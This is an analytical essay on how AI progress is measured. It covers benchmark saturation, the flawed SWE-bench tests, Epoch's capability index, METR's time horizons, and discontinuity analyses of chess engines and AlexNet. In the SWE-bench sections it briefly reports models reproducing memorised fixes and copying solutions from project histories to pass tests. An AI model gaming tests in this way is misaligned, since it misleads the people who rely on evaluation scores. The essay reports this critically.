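The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation, although the paper defines the two separately. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so any group of leaders with close scores appears to have reached it. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500, even though its top scores are only about 79%. The formula also inflates the index for middling scores, because *s*(1 − *s*) is larger there and a one-point gap counts as a closer tie at 79% than at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues call LiveBench stagnant. In slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design.

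Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. If all benchmarks took about the same time to saturate, the gap should be much larger. Newer benchmarks may therefore be saturating faster, but the five-report rule could produce the same pattern by admitting only new benchmarks that caught on very quickly.

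### Why a replaced benchmark always shows a rise

Researchers rarely publish a test that current models already pass. On the mathematics benchmark behind MATH-500, the best model in the original 2021 paper scored 6.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, the best model in the original paper scored 38.8%, and by late 2025 the leading model scored 87.7%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated and urges designers to look for tasks where models still struggle. In one trial, models were given an IKEA manual and photographs of the labelled parts, and had to find the step in which each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%, about where a designer would want a new benchmark to start.

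People usually drop a benchmark when scores are near the top, so its chart has to rise. A chart that runs from 20% to 90% would look much the same whether the field had advanced quickly or slowly. If people dropped a benchmark at 45% because they were bored with it, its chart would end there, but it would be unlikely to appear in a history of progress.

Readers can judge the pace of progress from how long each benchmark lasted and how much harder its successor was. In the table's hypothetical example, three tests follow one another, scores on each rise from 20% to 90%, and each test begins at the level of ability where the previous one ended. The units of ability are invented.

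| Test | Years in use | Points gained per year | Ability needed to go from 20% to 90% | Ability gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 17.5 | 12 units | 3 |
| B | 2 | 35 | 6 units | 3 |
| C | 1 | 70 | 3 units | 3 |

Scores rise four times as fast on test C as on test A, but the underlying pace is constant because each test covers a narrower range than the last. If all three tests had covered 12 units, the charts would look the same, but the pace would have quadrupled. The surveys contain some information about how long benchmarks last but almost none about the fourth column.

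### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

It can be hard to say why a benchmark was dropped, as the recent retirement of SWE-bench Verified shows. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model is given a bug report and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 problems from an older version, and for a while it was the standard measure of AI coding.

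On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which means the models had seen them in training.

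The stated reason for dropping the benchmark was its faults, but these are hard to separate from saturation. About 82 problems, 16% of the set, are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the real ceiling would be about 84%, and the leaders, at 80.9%, had nearly reached it. On that reading, scores that seemed to have stalled 19 points short of the maximum had saturated.

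Scores then rose again. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored 93.9%, according to *SWE-bench*, a page of reference notes on this family of tests. Even if it solved every sound problem, it must also have passed about 50 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, or some of the flaws may have mattered less than the reviewers thought. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning referred to a parameter that the problem didn't require and that came from the project's later release notes.

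The timing affects the record more than the official reason does. Most of the flaws had been there since 2024, when OpenAI considered the benchmark a strong signal. The company looked for them after progress slowed. If slow progress is what prompts people to audit a test, flat stretches will tend to disappear from the record for valid reasons, while equally flawed tests stay in use as long as their scores climb.

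The history of its successor, SWE-bench Pro, is consistent with this. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* points out that it covers four programming languages instead of one, so it differs from the old test in kind as well as difficulty. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the test only after this rise, judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, and withdrew its recommendation, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

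Changes in the testing set-up can also look like progress. When Epoch AI introduced a better set-up and larger limits on text in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's default chart now shows only results from the new set-up.

### One steady climb can produce all three shapes

Many of the curves in these surveys are not smooth, but ability may still have risen steadily. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and the score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5(*t* − *d*))), where *t* is the year and *d* is the test's difficulty.

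| Year | Easy test (*d* = 0) | Medium test (*d* = 2) | Hard test (*d* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 1% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

Scores on the easy test rise early and then level off, scores on the medium test climb fairly steadily, and scores on the hard test barely change until they rise sharply near the end. Ott and colleagues found these same three shapes, and here one perfectly regular process produces all of them. Real jumps in ability could produce them too.

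The timing of the bursts could help to tell the explanations apart. If ability rises steadily, tests of different difficulty should take off in different years, whereas a real jump should move many of them at once. Ott and colleagues have some evidence on this. For each new record, they calculated its share of the benchmark's whole rise,

*r* = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record).

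In language tasks, large shares of a benchmark's total gain cluster around 2018 and 2019. A change in what drove progress may explain this, since pretrained transformers arrived then, but researchers also launched many language benchmarks in those years, and the early records on a new benchmark often bring large gains. The shares on each benchmark also add up to 1, so a test that improved by two points in total weighs as much as one that improved by 60. The team found no simple pattern in vision.

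Saturated tests can also hide a jump in ability. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the cyber skills of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated. Epoch AI explains that this was one reason the two models seemed similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

Ott and colleagues present their survey more as a study of how people use benchmarks than of how AI capabilities grew. To learn about capabilities, you need systems that were tested on more than one benchmark. The reference notes on SWE-bench list two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview. Between them, the score rose by 13 points on Verified (80.8% to 93.9%) and by 24 on Pro (53.4% to 77.8%), so the gain in points was almost twice as large on Pro, the newer benchmark. The odds, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, rose by a factor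 of 3.7 on Verified and 3.1 on Pro, which are much closer. Epoch's Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to many benchmarks at once.

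## Statistical indexes that join old benchmarks to new ones

Old and new AI models often have no test in common. Developers rarely run a new model on tests that their last few models passed, or a 2020 model on questions it would certainly fail. Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams in different years, and they solve it with a statistical method called item response theory. Epoch AI and METR use versions of this method to draw one curve across many AI tests or tasks.

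### Item response theory

The theory gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on how far apart the two are:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the ability, *d* is the difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which controls how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, an ability one unit above the difficulty gives a 73% chance, and three units above gives 95%. With a slope of 3, one unit above gives 95%.

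The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is *a*(*θ* − *d*), so when the slope *a* is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whether the question is easy or hard.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer estimates them together from a table of which test-takers got which questions right. It adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula reproduces the table as closely as possible. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies this to AI by treating each system as a test-taker and each task, such as a video game, as a question.

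### Linking two tests

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one. The log odds of 90% are ln 9, or 2.2. If we treat each test as a single question with a slope of 1, and the score as the chance of success, the model's ability is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and, by the same calculation, 2.2 units below the new one's. The new test is therefore 4.4 units harder. Another model that has taken only the new test and scores 50% has an ability equal to that test's difficulty. That is 4.4 units above the old test's difficulty, so the model would score about 99% on the old test.

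The estimated gap between the tests is very sensitive to scores near the ceiling. If some of the old test's official answers are wrong, a model that really gets 99% of the questions right may be credited with only 90%. The log odds of 99% are 4.6, so the true gap is 6.8 units, and the scoring error understates it by 2.4. On Epoch's original scale, where the leading models gained 0.55 units a year on average, 2.4 units would be more than four years of progress.

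Models that link two benchmarks by taking both tend to score near the old test's ceiling and the new one's floor, because people usually replace a test after it saturates. On a 100-question test with slope 1, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.33 units at a score of 90% and 1.0 at 99%.

If no model has taken both tests, the data can't determine the gap in difficulty between them. You could add 10 units to the new test's difficulty and to the ability of every model that has taken only that test, and every predicted score would stay the same. A new driver of progress might have brought a leap of 10 units or none at all, and the data would fit equally well. Software may still report a gap, because most fitting methods are weighted slightly toward small or typical values, but that weighting would then determine the size of the jump.

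Even with a link, one ability per model may be too few. In this made-up example, a pretrained model and a later reasoning model have both taken both tests:

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability minus old test's difficulty | Ability minus new test's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 90% | 10% | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 95% | 60% | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The reasoning model is 0.7 units better than the pretrained model on the old test and 2.6 units better on the new one. A method that assigns each model a single ability score has to compromise, and it estimates a jump of about 1.7 if it weights the tests equally. If the reasoning model had taken only the new test, the pretrained model would be the only link between the tests, and the estimated jump would be 2.6. So when the driver of progress changes, the size of the estimated jump depends partly on which tests people ran.

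### How Epoch builds its index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs are missing. It excludes models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because they do little to link the tests.

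The formula is the one above with a whole benchmark in place of a question, so the average score on thousands of questions counts as one result. This let Epoch include benchmarks without published answers to individual questions. But splitting a benchmark in half would make it count double, even though the underlying answers were the same. To fix the scale, the paper gives WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

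When the paper dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. It also checked whether AI companies do better on the tests whose results they publish. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those tests, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences that large.

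These checks can't cover benchmarks that never entered the data. Epoch's collection prioritizes highly cited models and tests that are widely used and not yet saturated. Leaving out weaker models matters little, since the trend follows only the best ones. Leaving out unpopular tests could matter more, because people may have stopped using benchmarks for skills that hardly improved.

The assumption that one number can describe a model is also only roughly true. The paper finds that Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models must work out where a photograph was taken. It cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that a second number helps explain the scores. This number, which he called "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. The paper also says that it probably overestimates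 the difficulty of the newest tests, since most models are still near the bottom of the curve there.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the index, which is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each model. Its new scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. By September 2026 the best model had reached 167, and Epoch AI put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

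On this scale, a test's slope strongly affects how quickly scores on it rise. ARC-AGI, the puzzle test from the last section, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

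### The acceleration of April 2024

One purpose of a common scale is to find out whether progress has sped up. To see how well its method does this, the Rosetta Stone paper tested it on simulated data in which the true trend was known. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years with steadily rising capabilities, and at some point the rate doubles. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate, and each model takes a random quarter of them. The method estimates the capabilities from the scores alone, fits two straight lines that meet at an estimated breakpoint, and reports an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first.

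With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed, and in 54% under the worst conditions. If you thought beforehand that a doubling had a one in four chance, and the program never misses a real one, then at the 38% rate an alarm should raise your estimate to 47%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Its blog version gives the detection speed but leaves out the false alarms.

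The simulated worlds also satisfy the method's assumptions, because each model has a single ability and benchmarks get harder on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the latest models can do.

On the real data, the program placed a breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capabilities rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This is just below the paper's threshold of 2, so it does not count as a detected acceleration. With the sparser data back to 2019, the later rate is about 1.7 times the earlier one, and the change again falls in mid-2024.

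April 2024 was five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't explain the start of the acceleration, though every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The tests also changed at about the time the acceleration began. The paper lists 39 benchmarks, one more than its stated total, and 22 of them date from April 2024 or later. Only one, GPQA, came out in the year and a half before that. If the program underestimates the slopes of the new tests, it will overstate the gains on them. For example, a rise from 20% to 80% takes 1.4 units of ability on a test with slope 2, but the program would estimate 1.8 units if it set the slope at 1.5. This doesn't show that the acceleration is an artefact, and new tests may have appeared because models were improving faster. But I would not treat the date of the break as evidence about the models alone.

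The capabilities in the paper's table of notable models also do not appear to rise in a straight line. GPT-4, from March 2023, has 1.60; Claude 3 Opus, from a year later, has 1.67; and o1, from December 2024, has 2.28. On these figures, the frontier gained 0.07 units in a year and then 0.61 in about nine months, though unlisted models may have filled in some of that path.

### How METR builds its time horizon

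METR also fits a logistic curve, but it measures difficulty in human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. When several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, so attempts of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a task length of 60. An AI system then tries each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits

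*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *t* is the task length, *β* is the slope and *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, which is its time horizon. This is the item response formula with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. METR estimates both *h* and *β* separately for every system.

The horizon measures the human labour in the tasks, and the AI may finish in a fraction of that time. METR (2026) tries to correct the misreading that the horizon shows how long a system can work by itself. A system can also be unreliable on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 71 minutes.

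In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in this calculation. The fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong system, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve through its many successes falls to 50% later and gives a longer horizon. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the effect is reversed. The mistake had therefore made the overall trend slightly too steep. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

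### Why the newest values are unreliable

METR's suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. In January METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR's (2026) progress report for February already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", and the series ended in May with Claude Mythos.

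With so little data at the long end, small decisions matter a lot. METR tried several on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out tasks whose solutions are public | Falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Cap the length of every task at 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% for recent models |
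| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Falls by perhaps 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

The first row is strange because better performance on easy tasks gives a shorter time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. A logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the failures, the curve steepened and the horizon shrank.

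The last row involves a selection effect. METR found that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, so individual estimates can be far off. The tasks with the longest estimates rank at the top partly because their lengths were overestimated. The strongest systems get credit for solving these tasks, so their time horizons are probably too long and the line probably climbs too steeply at the end.

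METR judges that the choice of tasks matters more than any of these decisions. Its confidence intervals, often a factor of two in each direction, allow for that choice, and most reasonable alternatives give results within them. The doubtful values are only the last part of a series that runs from seconds to hours, so even a 60% error in the final point would remove little more than one doubling.

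### Does the choice of scale make the line straight?

Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. To conclude from a chart of scores that progress was steady, you also have to know that equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of progress. Many people object that charts of AI progress don't establish this, which has become known as the Y-axis problem.

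Epoch's Rosetta Stone paper finds that its capability measure *C* predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. The predicted horizon in minutes is e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). The table lists four models with their *C*, the horizon from this formula, and their score on an invented test with difficulty 2 and slope 3.

| Model | Capability | Implied horizon | Score on invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
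| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 33% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 88% |

All three columns put the models in the same order, but the size of the step from o1 to GPT-5 depends on the axis. It makes up 35% of the total rise in capability, 76% of the rise in minutes and 27% of the rise in score, so it looks ordinary on the first axis, very large on the second and like a slowdown on the third. The same progress is a straight line on Epoch's scale and an exponential curve in minutes, with a doubling time of about four months.

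METR could answer that minutes are a real unit, unlike index points, and Epoch AI itself calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". But on a linear axis in minutes, each doubling adds as much as all previous AI progress combined. Few people believe that a single model release adds that much. This is a reason to prefer METR's logarithmic axis, though that choice also needs justification.

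In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Over most of the range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time, as METR assumes, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose at all. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted held-out results better than the logistic baseline, with most of the gain coming from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

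They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), more closely than their own horizon estimates did. So METR's line is very nearly a plot of ability with the axis labeled in minutes. Steady progress in ability would look less steady on an accurate time axis, because systems would pass quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range.

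Even a line plotting ability depends on the choice of the logistic curve. The Rosetta Stone paper also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). But the two shapes give different distances near the ends. In the linking example, a straight line as steep as the middle of the logistic curve makes the new test 3.2 units harder instead of 4.4. Correcting the old score to 99% raises the gap to 3.6 with the straight line and 6.8 with the logistic curve. Since new models often score near the ends of some tests, the choice of shape affects how large their gains look.

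This criticism is limited because neither Epoch's method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate ability, so nothing in the calculation forces the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth on METR's chart as an empirical finding. A badly chosen axis could also be useful for forecasting. If someone fixes the axis in advance and the line continues on it, the forecast was right, even if nobody can say what a unit means. The choice of axis is therefore most damaging to claims that progress had no jumps or kept a constant rate. But both scales date from 2025, after most of the history they describe, so the straight line through the earlier years can't count as a successful forecast.

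The two charts also share some data and cover many of the same models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the tests in the index. For older benchmarks such as MMLU and WinoGrande, the index uses scores that developers reported themselves. Both Epoch's and METR's trends may have sped up in 2024, but the overlap makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

### Where the series begin

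The main results in the Rosetta Stone paper use data from 2023 onwards. Extending the data back to 2019 adds only about 100 scores and lowers the average pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The series in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also starts in 2019. Both begin seven years after AlexNet and about three decades after the decline of expert systems, so they cover only the latest change in what drove progress, the switch to reasoning models.

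Extending these indexes further back would require not only old scores but also tasks that both older and newer systems could attempt, whether the jump is from expert systems to deep networks or from AlexNet to language models. AlexNet sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories and can't attempt a coding task or answer an exam question. An expert system that diagnoses infections can't do any of these things. Both would fail all of METR's tasks, which would show only that their horizons are shorter than the shortest task.

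## Measures that stayed the same while methods changed

Some tests have been used long enough to measure systems from both before and after a change in methods. Chess programs have been rated on a single scale since 1984, and researchers scored the last image classifiers with designed features and the first successful deep network in the same annual contest. Because the benchmark is not replaced, series like these are the closest thing AI history has to a controlled comparison. They are not fully controlled, though, because the computers, questions and participants can change under the same name.

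### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has a fixed procedure for finding jumps, which it calls discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each new gain into years of progress at the earlier rate *r* and subtracts the years that actually passed:

*D* = (new value − last value)/*r* − years since the last value

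In AI Impacts' example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of at least 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

Because of the subtraction, a long stall followed by a catch-up does not count as a jump. If a measure doesn't change for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once, *D* is zero. That is reasonable for someone who made a forecast before the stall, since the measure ends up where they predicted. But a series could alternate between long stalls and sudden recoveries without any of the recoveries counting as a discontinuity.

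Whether the formula's result reflects a stall also depends on whether anyone took measurements during it. Suppose a score rises by 2 points a year from 0 to 40, stays at 40 for ten years, and reaches 60 in year 31. If people write down only new records, the last value dates from year 20. The 20-point gain equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and eleven years have passed, so there is no jump. If people measure every year, the last value dates from year 30, and the average rate since the start has dropped to 1.33 points a year. The same gain then equals 15 years of progress in a single year, which is a jump of 14 years. Annual contests and rating lists are therefore better places to look for stalls than curves of record scores from research papers, which leave out the years without a new record.

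### The Swedish chess list

For four decades, the Swedish Chess Computer Association played chess programs against each other at tournament time limits and published their ratings on the Elo scale. A program rated Δ rating points above its opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of the possible game points, where a draw is worth half a point. With a lead of 100 rating points, the expected score is 64%, and with a lead of 400 it is 91%. Item response theory uses the same formula, with a question in place of the opponent.

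AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump that put ratings more than ten years ahead of the trend. The top rating rose from 1631 to 3502, an average of 55 points a year. The most notable jump came in 2008, when the rating rose 303 points, from 2935 to 3238, putting it about four years ahead of the trend.

This result rules out less than it seems to. A ten-year discontinuity requires eleven years of progress in one year, which is about 600 rating points here. A program with that lead should score 97% against the previous year's champion, so even a very impressive leap would be too small to count.

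The top rating on the list also stalled, rising only 3 points from 2008 to 2013, when it reached 3241. But from 2007 to 2013, a period that includes both the jump and the stall, it rose by an average of 51 points a year, close to the usual rate. Because the jump and the stall nearly cancel out, they are easy to overlook on a chart that covers 34 years.

### Faster computers behind the steady line

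The association did not hold hardware constant. The 2008 jump coincided with a move from a 1.2 GHz processor to a faster one with several cores. In an earlier analysis quoted by AI Impacts, Katja Grace found that the average program on the list gained about 120 points at that time. Rating lists that kept the same hardware also recorded large jumps, because a strong new program, Rybka 3, had just come out. If the new computer accounts for 120 of the 303 points, Rybka 3 was about two years ahead of the trend instead of four.

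The top rating climbed more slowly while the leading programs ran on the same type of computer:

| Period | Processor | Top rating at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2709 to 2935 | 38 |
| 2008–2016 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3238 to 3366 | 16 |
| 2017–2021 | Ryzen 7 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 3406 to 3578 | 43 |

The top rating rose by 869 points between 2001 and 2021, and 343 of those points came in the two years when the processor changed. Some of the 343 came from better programs, but the straight line still combines gains from better programs with gains from faster machines. This fits Sutton's account of chess, in which much of the progress came from cheaper computation. Because the line combines both kinds of gain, we can't tell from it whether new ideas arrived steadily.

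The association ran some programs on two computers, which separates the effects of hardware and software more cleanly. On its last list, for December 2023, Arasan 23.4 scored 79 points more on the Ryzen than on the older Q6600. Pedone 3.1 gained 74 points, Chiron 5.01 gained 30 and The Baron 3.45 gained 28. The newer processor therefore added about as many points as half a year to a year and a half of progress at the long-run rate. These figures are rough, since *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* put Pedone's gain at 47 points, based on fewer games.

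### When neural networks learned to judge positions

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. For most of the list's history, the leading programs evaluated them with formulas that people had designed and tuned. Around 2020, programmers began replacing the formulas with small trained neural networks while keeping the rest of the program. This was a smaller version of the field's switch from designed features to trained networks.

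Conditions for measuring the effect were good, because both *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* give the same Ryzen processor as the latest platform. The final list, which Sandin, in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, posted on behalf of the association, includes seven successive versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, on that processor:

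| Stockfish version | Rating | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3502 | |
| 11 | 3529 | +27 |
| 12 (first with a neural network) | 3547 | +18 |
| 13 | 3569 | +22 |
| 14 | 3556 | −13 |
| 15 | 3573 | +17 |
| 16 | 3582 | +9 |

You couldn't find the switch from the ratings alone. Version 12 gained 18 points, which is about four months of progress at the long-run rate and less than version 11 had gained without a network. The margins of error are about 35 points for version 11 and 25 for version 12. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020) listed version 11 at 3558. Version 11's rating later fell by 29 points, although neither the program nor the processor had changed.

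Weaker programs gained more from neural networks. In the January 2022 list, Arasan was 74 points stronger with a network and Wasp was 114 points stronger. The new Komodo was more than 100 points stronger than the best version without one. Even a gain of 114 points equals only about two years of progress.

One explanation for Stockfish's small gain is that its programmers had already tuned the old formula so well that a network had little to add. Another is that ratings had saturated at the top of the list, where the eight best programs are within 18 points of each other. Sandin describes the top as "extremely congested". Stockfish 16 tied its 40-game matches with two of its main rivals, 20–20, and beat the much older Stockfish 8 by only 28–12. If strong programs rarely lose, most of their games end in draws, and the Elo formula treats draws as a sign of equal strength. The weaker programs'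 gains are what you would expect from saturation, but they also fit the first explanation.

The top rating rose by only 13 points in the three years after 2020, after typically rising by 55 points a year. The list therefore shows a smooth switch, but the neural network may still have been a large improvement that the scale had become too compressed to record. Hardware is a problem again in the last two years, when the leader was Lc0. Lc0 is built around a larger neural network, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* records that the association ran it on a graphics card.

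### AlexNet against two earlier contests

In the ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, the year AlexNet won.

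AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the previous year. AlexNet reduced it by another 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at that rate. Since only one year had passed, AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

Errors get harder to remove as they become rarer, so AI Impacts also tried two other scales. The table shows its three results and the error rate a 2012 system would have needed for a ten-year jump.

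| Scale | AlexNet's jump | Error rate needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | Below zero |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 9.7% |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 6 years | 13.3% |

On the first scale, no system could have made a ten-year jump. A perfect system would have cut the error rate by 25.8 points, equal to 10.75 years of progress, or a jump of 9.75 years after subtracting the year that had passed. The absence of a ten-year jump on that scale is therefore not evidence about AlexNet. On the other two scales a ten-year jump was possible, and AlexNet's jump was roughly half that size.

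The other problem is that the earlier trend consists of a single gain, from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had improved by 0.9 points instead of 2.4, the same calculation would have given a jump of eleven years.

Another estimate of the trend comes from the 2012 runner-up, which still used designed features. Its error rate was 26.2%, so two years of work on the older methods had cut the error by 2 points, or 1 point a year. AlexNet's error rate was 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's, a gain that would have taken almost ten years at that pace.

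The organisers of the ImageNet contest changed 321 of its 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced 90 more with dog breeds in 2012. The 2012 test included 120 breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart, so the older methods may have seemed to stall partly because the test had become harder. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%, then entered again with a partner in 2012 and had an error rate of 27.1%.

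Testing systems on the same photographs removes this problem. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, reports results on the 2010 photographs, the only contest version with public answers. The error rate was 28.2% for the 2010 winner, 25.7% for the best method published since then, and 17.0% for AlexNet. Assuming a year between each step, AlexNet was 2.5 years ahead of the earlier trend, close to the original estimate of three. Changing the categories therefore affected the estimate less than the choice of scale or earlier trend did.

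AlexNet also sped up progress. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, an average relative reduction of 40% a year, compared with a 9% reduction in 2011. AI Impacts' formula measures each jump separately, so a lasting change in speed can matter a great deal to a forecaster without producing a large discontinuity.

### A stall before the contest began

A benchmark can't show a stall that happened before it existed. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) write in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that researchers used networks of AlexNet's type heavily in the 1990s and then lost interest in them. A contest that began in 2010 has no results from that period.

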